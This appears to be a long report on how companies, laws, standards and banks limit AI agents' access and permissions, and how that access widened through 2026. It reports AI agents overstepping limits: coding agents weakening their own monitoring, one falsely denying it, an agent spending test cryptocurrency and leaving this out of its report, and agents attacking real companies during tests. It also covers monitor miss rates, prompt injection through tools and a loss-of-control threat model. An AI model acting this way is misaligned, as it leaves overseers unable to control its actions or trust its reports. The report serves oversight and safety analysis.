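### Agents that weakened the monitoring

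On October 20, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do this. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

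Misreading a routine instruction fits the definition of an overeager action. The false denial is harder to explain as overeagerness, though an agent can give a wrong account of its work without meaning to deceive. Two cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

An agent should not be able to change the system that monitors it, whatever its reason, just as it should not be able to influence whoever approves its requests. A company could enforce this rule by keeping the monitoring code where ordinary agents can't write to it. But OpenAI also wants agents to help with safety research, which can include improving the monitors. An agent with that job could propose changes for a person to apply, or work only on monitors that watch other agents.

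*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes another case, in which an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. The money at stake was trivial, but the omission matters because a supervisor with 46 hours of agent work to check will be tempted to rely on the agents' summaries. The wallet's transaction history would have shown the spending whatever the agent wrote, so a company should keep records that its agents can't edit and check the summaries against them.

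### Who decides, and what binds them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for severe risks. In all three, the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold. The main question for internal agents is whether the safeguards apply before a model is released.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI restricted what researchers may do with its model Astra because of preliminary evidence that it might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The April 2025 version of the framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and during development as well for one at the Critical level. Under that version, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on the advice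 of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the process.

Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to internal use in September 2025. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company said it would conduct safety case reviews for large-scale internal deployments once a model reached certain thresholds for AI research ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. The review commitment sets a condition for using a model inside the company but doesn't cover which tools the model may have.

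Anthropic now carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy partly through Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover internal use in detail, and the August edition is 186 pages long. They describe and assess the company's safeguards but do not themselves forbid anything. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions.

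The evidence behind such decisions can be thin. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to show whether this was true, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). People who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but 16 is a small sample, and the staff work for a company that benefits from finding that the model can't do the job.

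All three frameworks start from what a model can do rather than from a list of forbidden tools. This avoids rules that soon go out of date, but it leaves security teams, managers and the researchers who run the agents to decide on particular permissions. Most of the specific limits in this section, such as Anthropic's block on outbound traffic, are engineering decisions that the companies disclosed afterwards.

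Some of the companies' statements describe what they hope to do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify this and calls full safety cases an aspiration.

Microsoft has instead drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If OpenAI's long-running model had followed that last rule, it would have stayed inside its sandbox. But the code describes how a model should behave, so it protects a company only if training makes the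 model behave that way. When the article was published, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, according to The Next Web (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, October 2026). Under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

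Comparing agents to employees is useful because companies already know how to limit people they trust. A bank may require two employees to approve a large payment, even if it has no reason to suspect either of them. The same principle would prevent one agent from both changing the monitoring code and approving the change. The comparison is weaker in two ways. Employees may behave because they fear dismissal or prosecution, which may not influence a model, and a company may run 1,000 copies of a bad model, while a bad employee is only one person.

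The companies' measures and promises therefore differ a good deal in how firmly they restrict an agent:

| Measure or statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's clusters block outbound traffic by default | In operation, and enforced by the network |
| Astra runs only in higher-security research environments | Imposed in August 2026 under OpenAI's own framework |
| OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard | A commitment, but OpenAI judges when it applies |
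| Safety documentation should come before further frontier training | An intention, with a framework in preparation |
| Microsoft's models must fail a task rather than work around the rules | A draft, not yet used in training |

A company can drop even the firmest of these, except where a law requires them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that covers models under the European Union's AI Act, says that the Preparedness Framework also applies where the company's practices go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could presumably relax those extra practices without breaking the law.

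Competition gives a developer a reason to grant its internal agents broad access, because restricting them slows its research and a rival that doesn't restrict its own may get ahead. Leading figures at both OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for rules that would apply to everyone. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible.

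## What do laws, standards and outside parties require?

An agent's access often depends on several organisations. A hospital might run an agent on one company's model, in a second company's harness, with a tool from a third and a cloud server from a fourth. If the agent deletes patients' records, each company can say that another should have limited its access. Industry-wide rules therefore have to settle which organisation is responsible for each limit.

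### Dividing the responsibility

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, divides security work among five groups. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

- Model developers anticipate how others will use their models, assess the general risks, and work on defences against prompt injection and corrupted memory.
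- Deployers, which offer an agent to its users, can run it in a sandbox, apply least privilege, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs.
- Tool and harness providers supply parts that developers and deployers build into their products.
- Outside services, such as shops and websites, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- Users choose what to use an agent for, and grant or withdraw its permissions.

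The list gives tool and harness providers no duties, although the Forum later describes the harness as a natural control point because the agent's actions pass through it. The list assigns most of the hard limits to deployers, which is convenient for the Forum's members but also reasonable, since the hospital knows which records its agent needs and the model's developer doesn't. This division helps less when one company fills several of these roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when their own staff use their coding agents.

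Users are probably the weakest part of this arrangement because they may click through approval prompts. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that the prompts may then create only "the illusion of oversight". Some developers leave users less to decide by offering a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, or a directory of developer-vetted tools. Users can still add tools from outside the directory.

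The 2026 Singapore Consensus includes a companion report on agents, in which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give more specific guidance on least privilege.

| Role | Guidance on least privilege |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, check tool access before each call and limit the rate of calls |
| Deployer | Adapt the limits to its own setting, require fresh authorisation for anything outside them, and avoid giving the agent excessive access to the machine it runs on |
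| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access |
| Whoever controls the product | Enforce the isolation |

The last row helps settle disputes. If the hospital buys a finished agent from a model developer, the developer has to enforce the isolation. If the hospital builds its own, the hospital and its cloud platform have to enforce it. Assigning responsibility this clearly might have prevented the open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests, which resulted from a misunderstanding between two companies.

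The person who installs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw controls what it can access. Bengio and colleagues cite Huawei Cloud's advice to these deployers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

Permissions that last for only one task can also be inconvenient. The Frontier Model Forum considers them promising but points out that people use agents largely for recurring work. An agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day would need the same permissions again every day.

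### Guidance from standards bodies and cyber agencies

Government bodies in several countries now recommend least privilege for agents. The following summaries come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Body | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Limit the tools available to each agent, and enforce the limits through robust authentication and authorisation |
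| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (draft) | Give each agent only the execution privileges it needs, customised to that agent |
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI centre | Use finely graded levels of trust that depend on how the agent is set up |
| OWASP, a non-profit software security group | Validate tool access before execution, limit the rate of calls and detect attempts to get around the limits |
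| China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Enforce least privilege and prohibit agents from using administrator privileges |
| China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | Strictly limit what OpenClaw-type agents can do and review their permissions periodically |

The Chinese ministry's ban on administrator privileges is the most specific of these. A company can easily tell whether it has complied, whereas "only what it needs" leaves room for argument about almost any permission. But all of this is advice, and Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as a baseline for agent security that is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

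Western cyber agencies have focused on specific weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on prompt injection, which arises when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. It also cites May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency on the Model Context Protocol, the standard through which many agents get their tools. The protocol lets users restrict an agent's tools for each task, but the security of these restrictions depends on how carefully each company implements them, so adopting the protocol isn't enough to show that a company's agents are under control.

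Several bodies also want each agent to have its own identity. Bengio and colleagues report that IMDA wants organisations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. China's internet regulator has called for a central registration platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities.

Companies have begun to sell products for managing agents' identities and permissions. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) quotes a Microsoft vice president, Nadim Abdo, who wrote that an agent "should begin with no authority" and receive only what an approved task needs. Abdo's post also promotes Microsoft's own products of this kind. His advice is sound anyway, and it adds little to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule from 1975.

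### How Europe's code treats tools

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

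The chapter covers models rather than complete systems, but developers must still consider the software that others may build a model into and the computing power it will have in use, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. A developer that tests a model without its likely tools would therefore fall short of the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must examine affordances, such as the degree of human oversight, as a source of risk. The Code's appendix on risk sources also lists access to tools.

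New affordances, such as access to tools, can lead to new tests. Developers run quick evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power in use "and/or affordances". The "and/or" seems to let a developer test a model at fixed intervals and give it a new tool the day after a test without triggering another test.

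The Code is weaker on internal use. It covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and it asks developers to consider the models they use as well as those they sell. But it requires a full risk assessment only before a model goes on the market and after certain later changes. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a report to the EU's AI Office that is due at the same points. A developer's own agents may have used the model for months before it goes on the market. A model that the developer never releases, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August, might never require either one.

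If the assessment finds an unacceptable risk, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again, but it can usually choose which safeguards to add. The Code comes closest to prescribing an access limit in its security measures, which allow access to model weights only for the people and software that need it.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents. According to BCLP, a law firm, the most urgent reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline.

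According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill, but it had not passed Congress by mid-November 2026, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). Three states have their own laws for large developers of the most advanced AI models, called frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state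 law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

| Rule | Framework | Incident reports | Outside audit | Particular limit on agents' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | The AI Office receives the full version | Yes, within days | No, but a self-assessment at least every 12 months | No |
| California SB 53 | Published | Within 15 days | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Published | Within 72 hours | No | No |
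| Illinois SB 315 | Published | Yes | Yearly from 2028 | No |

None of the four specifies which tools an agent may have. Like the companies' own frameworks, they do not list forbidden tools. Such a list would soon go out of date, but without one, a company can follow all of these rules and still give its agents production credentials if its framework allows it.

As signed in 2025, SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send regular summaries of its assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

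The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that the attack on Hugging Face met neither test. Yet other companies could learn from an incident without injuries before a worse one happens.

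SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits them from misleading the public about whether they do. If Anthropic's framework stated that its clusters block outbound traffic, leaving a route open could break the law. This makes companies' own rules more binding, but also gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

The White House has used voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the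 companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Those standards could limit what internal agents may access, which would make the Accord more specific than any of the laws. The schedule is odd because companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The Accord itself imposes no fine for breaking a voluntary commitment, whereas the RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

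### Services that refuse agents

A bank or website can keep an agent out without a new law. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because of the risk to its clients and itself. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the bank blocks agents it detects trying to use customers' banking credentials to get into accounts.

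Brown, citing CNBC's report of the same day, writes that an agent can still read some data, such as an account balance, through a connector such as Plaid, which links bank accounts to other apps. The agent can't send money or pay a bill, and the bank gave no date for allowing more.

The ban addresses a real problem, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, and the bank can't limit it to paying one bill. A read-only connection stays read-only even if a prompt injection takes over the agent. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) mentions an Axios report that some outside agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

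JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to keep rivals out, because it is testing its own AI product. Banking Dive describes Smart Cash as a tool that automatically moves customers' money between their checking accounts and higher-earning brokerage products. The bank can set this tool's limits and switch it off, which it can't do with an agent run by Meta, so treating the two differently isn't necessarily unfair. The bank's motives will be easier to judge once outside agents can ask for narrow permissions, such as paying a single named bill. If the bank refuses those too, safety will be a less convincing explanation for keeping the agents out.

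Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* that other large American banks have also restricted agents. The German bank Scalable Capital gives agents limited access. In August it let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform, according to Hong. The assistants can set up savings plans and place trades, but customers have to approve the trades, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. These limits prevent a hijacked assistant from emptying the account, though a customer could still approve a bad trade.

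A service can refuse only the agents it recognises, and an agent that types a customer's password into an ordinary browser may look like the customer. Bengio and colleagues describe one remedy, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that the website can confirm where they came from. Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which would let a personal agent identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

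These standards will help with agents that identify themselves, but they won't expose an agent that pretends to be a person. A signature from the right agent also doesn't prove that the customer asked for the particular payment. PAuth, the experimental system that compares each transfer with the user's original request, was designed to check this.

### California's case against OpenAI

A court could also impose limits that no legislature has written. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws on its first page rather than SB 53. One covers public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community, and the other covers unfair competition, which includes misleading the public.

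The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept these tests under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

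According to Barmann, OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This response has some merit, since Anthropic's models also attacked real companies during tests. But it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies or misled the public about them.

The California Attorney General is asking for civil penalties and for court orders to end the alleged nuisance and restrain OpenAI. Civil penalties punish the defendant, whereas damages, Barmann's term for the money sought, compensate victims such as Hugging Face. The orders could matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests from the internet, which would legally limit what its agents may reach. Other companies would not have to obey the order, though it might influence them. The judge would have to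 decide what counts as adequate isolation, and could use the guidance on sandboxes and least privilege as evidence of what a careful company does.

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports that California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. If California wins on this point, a company that announces a limit and doesn't maintain it will risk a lawsuit even where no law requires the limit. Some companies may then maintain their limits more carefully, and others may announce fewer.

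Liability also gives a developer a financial incentive to prevent losses that would otherwise fall mostly on outsiders. In the earlier hypothetical, a company that had to pay for all the damage would lose money by relying on automatic review alone, so it would have a reason to switch to the disposable copy. This works only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company, which took three months in the Medicare portal case.

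### Who can check that a limit is in force?

Someone with access to a computing cluster can easily test its network limits. For example, they can check whether it blocks outbound traffic by trying to open an outside website. But few people outside the company can run this test.

Users can check little beyond the settings on their screens. Outside services can observe an agent only when it contacts them, so JPMorgan can enforce its own ban but can't tell what else a customer's agent may access. A deployer can test whether forbidden actions are blocked in its own environment, but it relies on the supplier for information about anything that runs on the supplier's servers.

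Regulators mostly receive documents. Companies that sign the EU Code (Samwald et al.) give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it. However, the Code requires only a high-level description of safety measures, so an official could read the whole framework without learning whether a particular cluster can reach the internet. The company also assesses its own adherence to the framework.

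State investigators can demand more, but companies may resist. California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also accused of withholding details about the full set of incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The investigation did produce the figure of more than 80 losses of control. A group of 15 states is also demanding information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

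Independent auditors are the most promising addition, if they can test live systems as well as read policies. Brown suggests three questions for any company that uses agents: does the permission expire, is the limit stored somewhere the model can't edit, and can a named person shut the agent off? These questions would also suit an auditor, who can answer all three by testing the system.

Limits that depend on a model's judgement are much harder to audit. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. To be 95% confident that a reviewing model misses fewer than 1% of dangerous actions, an auditor would need to see it catch every one in about 300 realistic cases. Anthropic's published test of real overeager actions had only 52.

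Any audit can also go out of date as soon as someone changes a setting. Logs can cover the time between audits, and the EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Bengio and colleagues find that regulators increasingly expect logs to be tamper-evident, meaning nobody can alter them without leaving a trace. That protects the records a company has, but an auditor also needs to know that none are missing. For example, Anthropic's first search for incidents overlooked a whole set of test runs.

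## Does access widen over time, and on what evidence?

An audit describes an agent's access at one moment, but in 2026 the leading companies changed what their products could do by default every few months. These changes matter because many users keep the default settings.

| 2026 | Change | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic previews auto mode in Claude Code | Team customers who turn it on |
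| April | OpenAI releases Auto-review in Codex | Users who choose it |
| August | Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default | Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September | OpenAI launches Dots, its personal agents | Pro subscribers |
| October | Anthropic previews Claude Duet, its own personal agent | Some US subscribers, by waitlist |
| Late October | Auto mode becomes the default in most Claude apps | Pro, Max and Team plans |
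| December | OpenAI extends Dots | Plus subscribers worldwide |

Auto mode and Auto-review gave the agents no new tools, but removed the person who used to approve each exception. This widened access for agents whose users had read every approval prompt. But users started a quarter of Claude Code's sessions with all checks off, and switching to auto mode would add a restriction for them. The personal agents widened access more clearly, because they work in people's email, calendars and online accounts.

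### The evidence for each step

By default, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and command. Anthropic's preview announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, described the new mode as less risky than skipping all checks but still advised people to use it in isolated environments. Anthropic also reported that month that the reviewer missed 17% of overeager actions.

By August, Anthropic had added the experiment with planted commands, the outside attacks and the comparison of flagged sessions to its evidence. It no longer advised isolation for everyone, only personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. It also left auto mode optional at first for Enterprise and cloud customers, to give their administrators time to review the change. Although the individual tests had weaknesses, Anthropic had much more evidence for this step than for the preview.

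Anthropic gave less evidence for the October step. It announced the step in a note added to the August article, where it also said that the article's data are specific to Claude Code. Those results may not apply to other apps, because a programmer can usually restore an old version of a file, but a sent email can't be taken back.

For Auto-review, OpenAI published the approval rates and artificial tests described earlier. Trębacz and colleagues add that sessions in this mode soon accounted for most of the tokens OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. This level of use shows that staff found the mode convenient, but not that it was safe.

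Personal agents such as Dots had a more limited predecessor. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, connections to apps such as Google Drive, and a command line with limited network access. Dots work continuously on responsibilities the user gives them, such as watching for an increase in an internet bill. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

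OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several safeguards: each Dot has its own computer, users can write rules about what it may do, and a separate check runs before it acts. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users also have to approve purchases.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers Dots, in an exercise based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. This is a large improvement on a failure that really happened, but a hacking exercise is weak evidence of whether a Dot will send an email its user didn't want.

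Computing costs seem to have decided much of the timing. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why only Pro subscribers had Dots at first. He said the agents need a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI attributed the December expansion to better efficiency. It had also tried Dots with some Plus subscribers in November, so it presumably had some evidence about how the agents would behave with a wider group.

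Anthropic released its competing agent, Claude Duet, more cautiously. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) says that Duet uses the auto mode reviewer, never directly sees passwords, and has a new check against leaks of sensitive information. Red teams and an outside security firm attacked it before release. This is only partly reassuring, because a customer would need to know how often the attacks succeeded and what the firm was allowed to try.

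Access continued to grow in November. Anthropic's *Release notes* list a trial feature that lets American subscribers link their bank accounts so that Claude can show balances and answer questions about spending. As described, this feature only reads data. Another trial feature, for companies, lets Claude see an employee's screen and work in the desktop apps the employee allows, where it can change almost anything those apps can change.

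### From tools that read to tools that act

Product announcements show what companies offer but not what people use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, is an attempt to measure use. The count of 177,436 public tools mentioned at the start comes from this study.

Stein searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery for MCP servers, small programs that each offer agents a bundle of tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the 73,338 candidates to 19,388 by removing entries that were not really servers. It then sorted the remaining servers' tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

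To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download counts from two large software registries.

| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |

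The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, gives the first starting figure as 24%, a difference that hardly affects the trend. Only 36% of all published tools in the collection can act. The shift therefore comes from which tools developers choose to download, especially those that control a browser or a computer.

Downloads are a rough measure of use because they count installations, not how often an agent calls a tool. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server offers 15 tools that click or type and five that read, one installation adds 15 action uses, even if the agent only reads pages. The counts also leave out most ready-made connections in consumer chatbots. Downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in just over a year, so the early figures cover a small group of enthusiasts.

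The number of payment servers rose about 34-fold, but the number of public tools of all kinds rose about 36-fold over the same period, so payments may not have become a larger share of the total.

The study is good evidence that developers increasingly equip their agents to act, but weak evidence about how often agents do so, and it can't show whether a person approves each action. The growth of general-purpose tools may matter most for anyone setting limits. Stein points out that a tool for sending cryptocurrency has a clear risk, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware, so a rule about the browser has to depend on what the agent is doing with it.

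### Apollo's argument about where this leads

Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, expect access to keep widening, even if developers start out careful. Their main premises are that AI systems will keep getting more capable and that, because better systems will be worth more in important settings, companies and governments will face growing pressure to give these systems more tools and permissions. An organisation that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't.

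Together, these trends lead to what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get for itself, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Loss of control here means anything from great, hard-to-contain damage to human extinction. People could create this state by granting the access, or a system could do so by getting around its limits.

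Something would still have to trigger the disaster. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers, misalignment and a malfunction in a system whose goals are fine. Even if researchers solved alignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction. They conclude that a loss of control would very probably happen eventually unless safeguards continue to prevent it.

The argument that disaster will eventually happen holds only if the risk never reaches zero and doesn't fall quickly. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, it would reach about 63% over a century. If the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Stix and colleagues have a reason to doubt that the risk will fall, since each new model, tool or permission changes it, but they don't estimate the rate.

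### When access has narrowed

The second premise is easier to test, because access also narrowed in 2026. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations in the summer and ended live internet access for internal evaluations in October. OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model that kept evading its limits. Abdullahi reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that the UK AI Security Institute is tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring while trying to keep its tests realistic.

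These cases show that organisations can give up useful access when they have a strong enough reason. But nearly all followed an incident, and most concerned testing or internal work, not products with paying customers. Many of the restrictions were partly temporary. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed its cyber evaluations with new safeguards, along with most of its paused training. OpenAI restored limited access to its model after adding monitoring.

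This fits a weaker version of Apollo's premise, in which access widens until something goes wrong, narrows, and then widens again with better protection. That may be an acceptable way to learn from small accidents, but it fails if the first serious accident is irreversible, which is the case that worries Stix and colleagues.

Economic pressure doesn't always favour wider access. JPMorgan refuses outside agents that log in with its customers' passwords, and it could lose money if it let in a bad one. The pressure to widen access is probably strongest where the company that benefits from an agent does not pay for the damage the agent causes.

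### The same permissions as employees

Trębacz and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in April, said that "We should aim for a future where agents like Codex can be trusted" with the same level of permissions as employees. They said this future had not arrived and called it the far future, but added in a footnote that this might mean as soon as late 2026.

It is reasonable to aim for an agent trustworthy enough to have an engineer's access, because it could repair a system at night without waiting for anyone to wake up. But giving agents the same permissions as engineers has problems. Employees don't all have the same access, and many have far more than they use, so a company that copied an engineer's permissions to an agent would copy the unused ones as well.

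Software can reissue an agent's permissions for each task, so even a perfectly trustworthy agent could work with narrower access than a human colleague, as long as it could get more access when a task required it.

### What could justify a wider grant

Suppose a company's email assistant writes drafts that a person approves. Before letting it send messages on its own, the company could reasonably ask for four things.

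A developer should test an assistant with the same tools, data and permissions it will have in use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when they arrived directly in a chat, but worked more often through tools and outside content. Testing an email assistant only in a chat window would therefore make it look safer than it is. Published results of such tests are often hard to find. Gizmodo describes an MIT survey of 30 agents in which 23 offered no information on third-party safety testing, and only four had safety reports about the agent itself and not just its underlying model.

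The company also needs a record of incidents and near misses. While people still approve the drafts, it can record every draft that would have caused harm as a near miss. If the company will tolerate at most one seriously wrong message in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 in a row without one to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low. Since many people approve without reading, someone should check a random sample carefully instead of counting approvals as successes. At Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions included a blocked action. A figure like that becomes useful once someone works out how many of the blocks prevented harm.

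Outsiders can check whether such a record is honest. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. The four organizations will work in a secure environment at OpenAI, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

The next step is a staged trial. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stage their releases by the number of users, which limits how many people a failure affects. Staging the permissions would also help. For example, the assistant could message only colleagues at first, then existing customers, then strangers, with a daily limit at each stage. Early users may be unusually skilled or careful, so good results with them don't guarantee good results with everyone.

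Finally, the company must be able to take the access back. For example, administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. For the email assistant, the company should decide before the trial which failures will end the trial and who can end it, because people will be reluctant to lose a tool they rely on. It should also practise cancelling the assistant's credentials. These steps can't recall an email that has already been sent, so a delay of a few minutes before sending might be more useful than a way to turn the assistant off quickly.

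### Can one company hold back?

A company that follows all these steps will release some features later than a rival that doesn't. Forlini presents the December release of Dots as part of OpenAI's fight with Meta's agent, Muse. To see why the delay matters, suppose two companies sell similar agents, and one company's yearly profit depends on both companies' choices as follows.

| | Rival restricts access | Rival widens access |
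|---|---|---|
| Company restricts access | $10 million | $5 million |
| Company widens access | $12 million | $8 million |

Each company earns more by widening access, whatever the other does. So both widen it and earn $8 million each, although they would have earned $10 million each if both had held back. If each also had to pay $4 million for the harm that its wider access does to outsiders, each would earn more by restricting access, whatever the other did.

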